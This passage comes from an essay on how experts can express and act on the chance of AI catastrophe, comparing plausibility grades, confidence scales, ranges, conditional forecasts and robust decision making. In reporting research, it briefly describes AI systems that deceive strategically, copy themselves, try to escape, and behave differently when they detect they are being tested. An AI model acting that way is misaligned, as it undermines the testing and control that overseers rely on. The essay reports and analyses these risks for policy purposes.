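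Lohn admits that having several techniques with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. He also concedes that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that officials should be equally sceptical of all three. He aims to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, but doesn't promise better accuracy.

The die example makes the method look more solid than it is for AI, because a die's probabilities come from counting its sides and the future of AI has nothing equivalent to count. Plausibility is also a poor guide to which dangers deserve attention, because it is close to 100% for anything that nobody has studied. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but an official who acted on them would be responding mainly to a lack of research. A journalist who can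 turn Christiano's comparison into "about 10%" can also write that experts consider AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible. The two questions are still worth asking, because experts can answer them in ordinary sentences. An expert who has to describe the evidence against catastrophe will find it harder to give only a number.

### Grading the evidence in words

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that makers must assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for this risk without giving a probability. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured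 what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They classed a study as "speculative" if it failed badly on any of these, whatever its result.

They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and gave six of the eight properties that same grade. They graded autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it reached opposite conclusions. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use.

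Unlike a percentage, these grades show a reader which parts of the argument have experiments behind them and what is wrong with those experiments. But most people would take "weakly plausible" to mean unlikely, so Uuk and colleagues have to explain that it doesn't. The label also clashes with Lohn's vocabulary, in which a danger with little evidence on either side is highly plausible. A minister who read both documents could reasonably think they contradict each other.

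The grades also depend heavily on the judges' thresholds. The judges rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, "weakly implausible". Under stricter scoring it would have been "highly implausible", and under more generous scoring perhaps "weakly plausible". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from over 100 experts, states that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably. Uuk and colleagues graded studies of systems available up to mid-2025, and they expect such assessments to lag behind the technology.

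A low grade may be permanent. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers can't responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, for example by letting a model try to escape for real. A regulator who waits for a better grade might therefore not act until an accident provides the evidence.

### Likelihood and confidence

The UN's climate panel uses two scales. Its likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, though Budescu found that many readers misinterpret its phrases. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Using both scales, the panel's 2021 report judged that if emissions are very high, seas will likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave, and marked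 that figure "low confidence". Coastal engineers could therefore see the worst case without mistaking it for a well-supported forecast.

Hinton already does roughly this. His BBC remarks amount to a probability of around 10%, held with very low confidence. Stating the low confidence gives listeners more information than the 10% alone and discourages them from treating the matter as settled, provided that reporters quote both.

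American intelligence agencies also distinguish probability from confidence, but many analysts blur the two in practice. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference in their study of precision with a fair coin, which anyone would say with high confidence has a 50% chance of landing heads. The agencies' January 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a guide to fourteen phrases for probability, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could only guess how probable each agency thought it was, and most would treat confidence as a substitute for probability. A "low confidence" p(doom) could likewise be misread as a low p(doom).

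### What coarser numbers lose

Someone who isn't sure of a figure could also say something vaguer, such as "low" or "under 15%" instead of 3%. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses, using their 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions about world affairs. They sorted the forecasts into equal bands, replaced each forecast with the middle of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three bands, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Seven bands correspond to the phrases that intelligence agencies use for probability, three to confidence levels, and two to bare expressions such as "we judge that". The table shows how much worse the average score became.

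| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. These look large partly because their original scores were so good that any worsening is large in proportion. Even so, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, each about nine points wide.

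Most published p(doom)s fall in the lowest of the seven bands. Rounding to the middle of that band, 7%, would multiply the superforecasters' 0.38% by about 18. In this band, rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For all forecasters together, the average score got 3.4% worse but the median score improved slightly. Precision about small chances is therefore useful from people with a proven record and nearly useless from many others. The forecasts in the study came, on average, only 76 days before the question closed.

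A speaker could give a range, such as "somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100." This would avoid false precision but keep the part of the estimate that could change a decision. Ranges of equal width in percentage points work better for elections than for extinction, because estimates of extinction risk differ by multiples.

### Ranges and distributions

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty by giving a range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a fact about a topic such as immigration or global warming, and some were also told that the figure was uncertain, either with a numerical range or in words. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty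 was expressed in words. An expert who says 5% to 20% instead of 10% therefore probably loses little trust. A range as wide as 0.1% to 25% may be riskier, because it rules out so little that readers could fairly wonder what the expert knows.

Unlike a range, a full distribution shows which values the speaker considers more likely. An older essay, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, shows what a distribution adds and how easily it can be reduced to a single number again. Bates adapted a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in sequence. For instance, people must have strong incentives to build and use powerful AI, and safe versions must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps had happened. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and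 multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

Next, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Low answers have this much influence because no other answer can raise the product. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change that.

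Bates's main point was that single figures mislead, but the essay still led with one, 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, an average that gives more weight to low values. The ordinary mean is still close to 18.7%, because the average product of independent draws equals the product of the averages. As in the earlier example of the three urns, the ordinary mean is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for a precaution. The same results can therefore support two headline figures that differ by a factor of 12.

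The distribution is useful for a different decision, how much to spend on research. If the risk is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, research that could tell these cases apart is very valuable. Bates found that the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system. However, the spread in the simulation comes from disagreement among 42 people, not from knowledge of how the risk itself varies. Each run also mixes answers from different people, so it may combine one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next.

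### Forecasts with conditions

A conditional forecast gives the chance of catastrophe if some observable thing happens first. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert's estimates were 0.08% for 2030, 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. A reader who thinks the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything in between, gets 6% for 2100 and can raise that figure if progress speeds up.

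This gives people a reason to keep following the subject rather than treat it as settled. It also answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people deciding what to do need the risk under each course of action, but only partly, because a probability given some condition doesn't show what the condition causes. If governments pass strict AI laws mostly after frightening accidents, forecasters could sensibly give a higher chance of catastrophe with such a law than without one, even if the law itself makes everyone safer. An official who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the law raises the risk, so forecasters need to be asked what would happen if the government passed the law as things stand now.

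Good conditions for a conditional forecast are hard to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between questions that will be answered soon and questions that matter for the distant outcome. They suggest using groups of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run danger but only weakly related to the others, so that each adds new information. They also doubt that a bare number will persuade many people, and would reward forecasters for their explanations as well as their accuracy.

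The usefulness of even a well-chosen condition depends on its exact wording. In the same 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the order because the models had already been released. It had to apply its own rule, but anyone waiting for the official answer would have ignored highly relevant news.

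The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then" commitments, in which some AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on a p(doom), but someone has to notice when the condition is met. The report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

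### Planning without an agreed probability

The same report is the nearest thing AI has to the climate panel's assessments. It quotes numerical forecasts for AI progress but uses words for loss of control. In one pilot study it cites, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two within the next few years. Superforecasters gave 8%, which rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. On loss of control, the report tells policymakers to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because it was so severe.

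That wording shows the disagreement, which a survey median does not. But readers can't tell whether "modest" means 1% or 20%, so they can't judge whether a given precaution is worthwhile. They could also treat "uncertain" as a reason to stop thinking about the matter. The 2026 report guards against this by listing the abilities that would make loss of control possible and the gaps in the evidence about each one.

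The report borrows four scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The report calls all four plausible, gives no odds, and recommends planning for several of them at once. Planning for several futures is also the starting point of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed for problems such as climate change and water supply. Planners calculate how a proposed policy would do in many possible futures, often thousands. They find out what the futures in which it fails have in common, then change the policy or compare it with others. They want a policy that does acceptably in nearly all of the futures, even if it is the best in none.

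One common measure is regret, which is how much more a policy costs in some future than the best policy would have cost there. In the earlier example, full precaution costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the precaution's regret is 0.9, because doing nothing costs only 0.1 on average. If the chance is 25%, the regret of doing nothing is 24, because it costs 25 on average. A planner who wants to avoid large regrets takes the precaution without deciding which probability is right.

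Planners would then test that result by adding futures in which the precaution fails or backfires. If the precaution were useless, its regret would be 1. If it raised the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, its regret would be 6, still far below the 24 for doing nothing. Doing nothing would become the safer choice only if the precaution could raise the chance by more than 23 points. Planners can judge whether it could do that much damage without a p(doom), and people who disagree tenfold about the chance of catastrophe may well agree on the answer.

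The method can also find weak points in real policies. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, if training methods improve at the fastest rate now thought likely, developers in 2030 could match the abilities of today's models with 10 to 100 times less computing power. A fixed limit would then miss the models it was meant to catch. A limit that regulators review every year, or one based on what models can do, would work in more of the futures. The report recommends that regulators consider frameworks that can "adapt or remain robust" as the pace changes.

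But planners still have to choose which futures to include. In the example, a sceptic who allowed no chance of catastrophe above 1% would find that doing nothing has no regret in any future, and would reject the precaution. Someone who included a future in which the precaution raised the risk by 30 points would also reject it. Whoever draws up the list can determine the recommendation in advance without stating a probability, and a reader who saw only the recommended policy would have no number to question.
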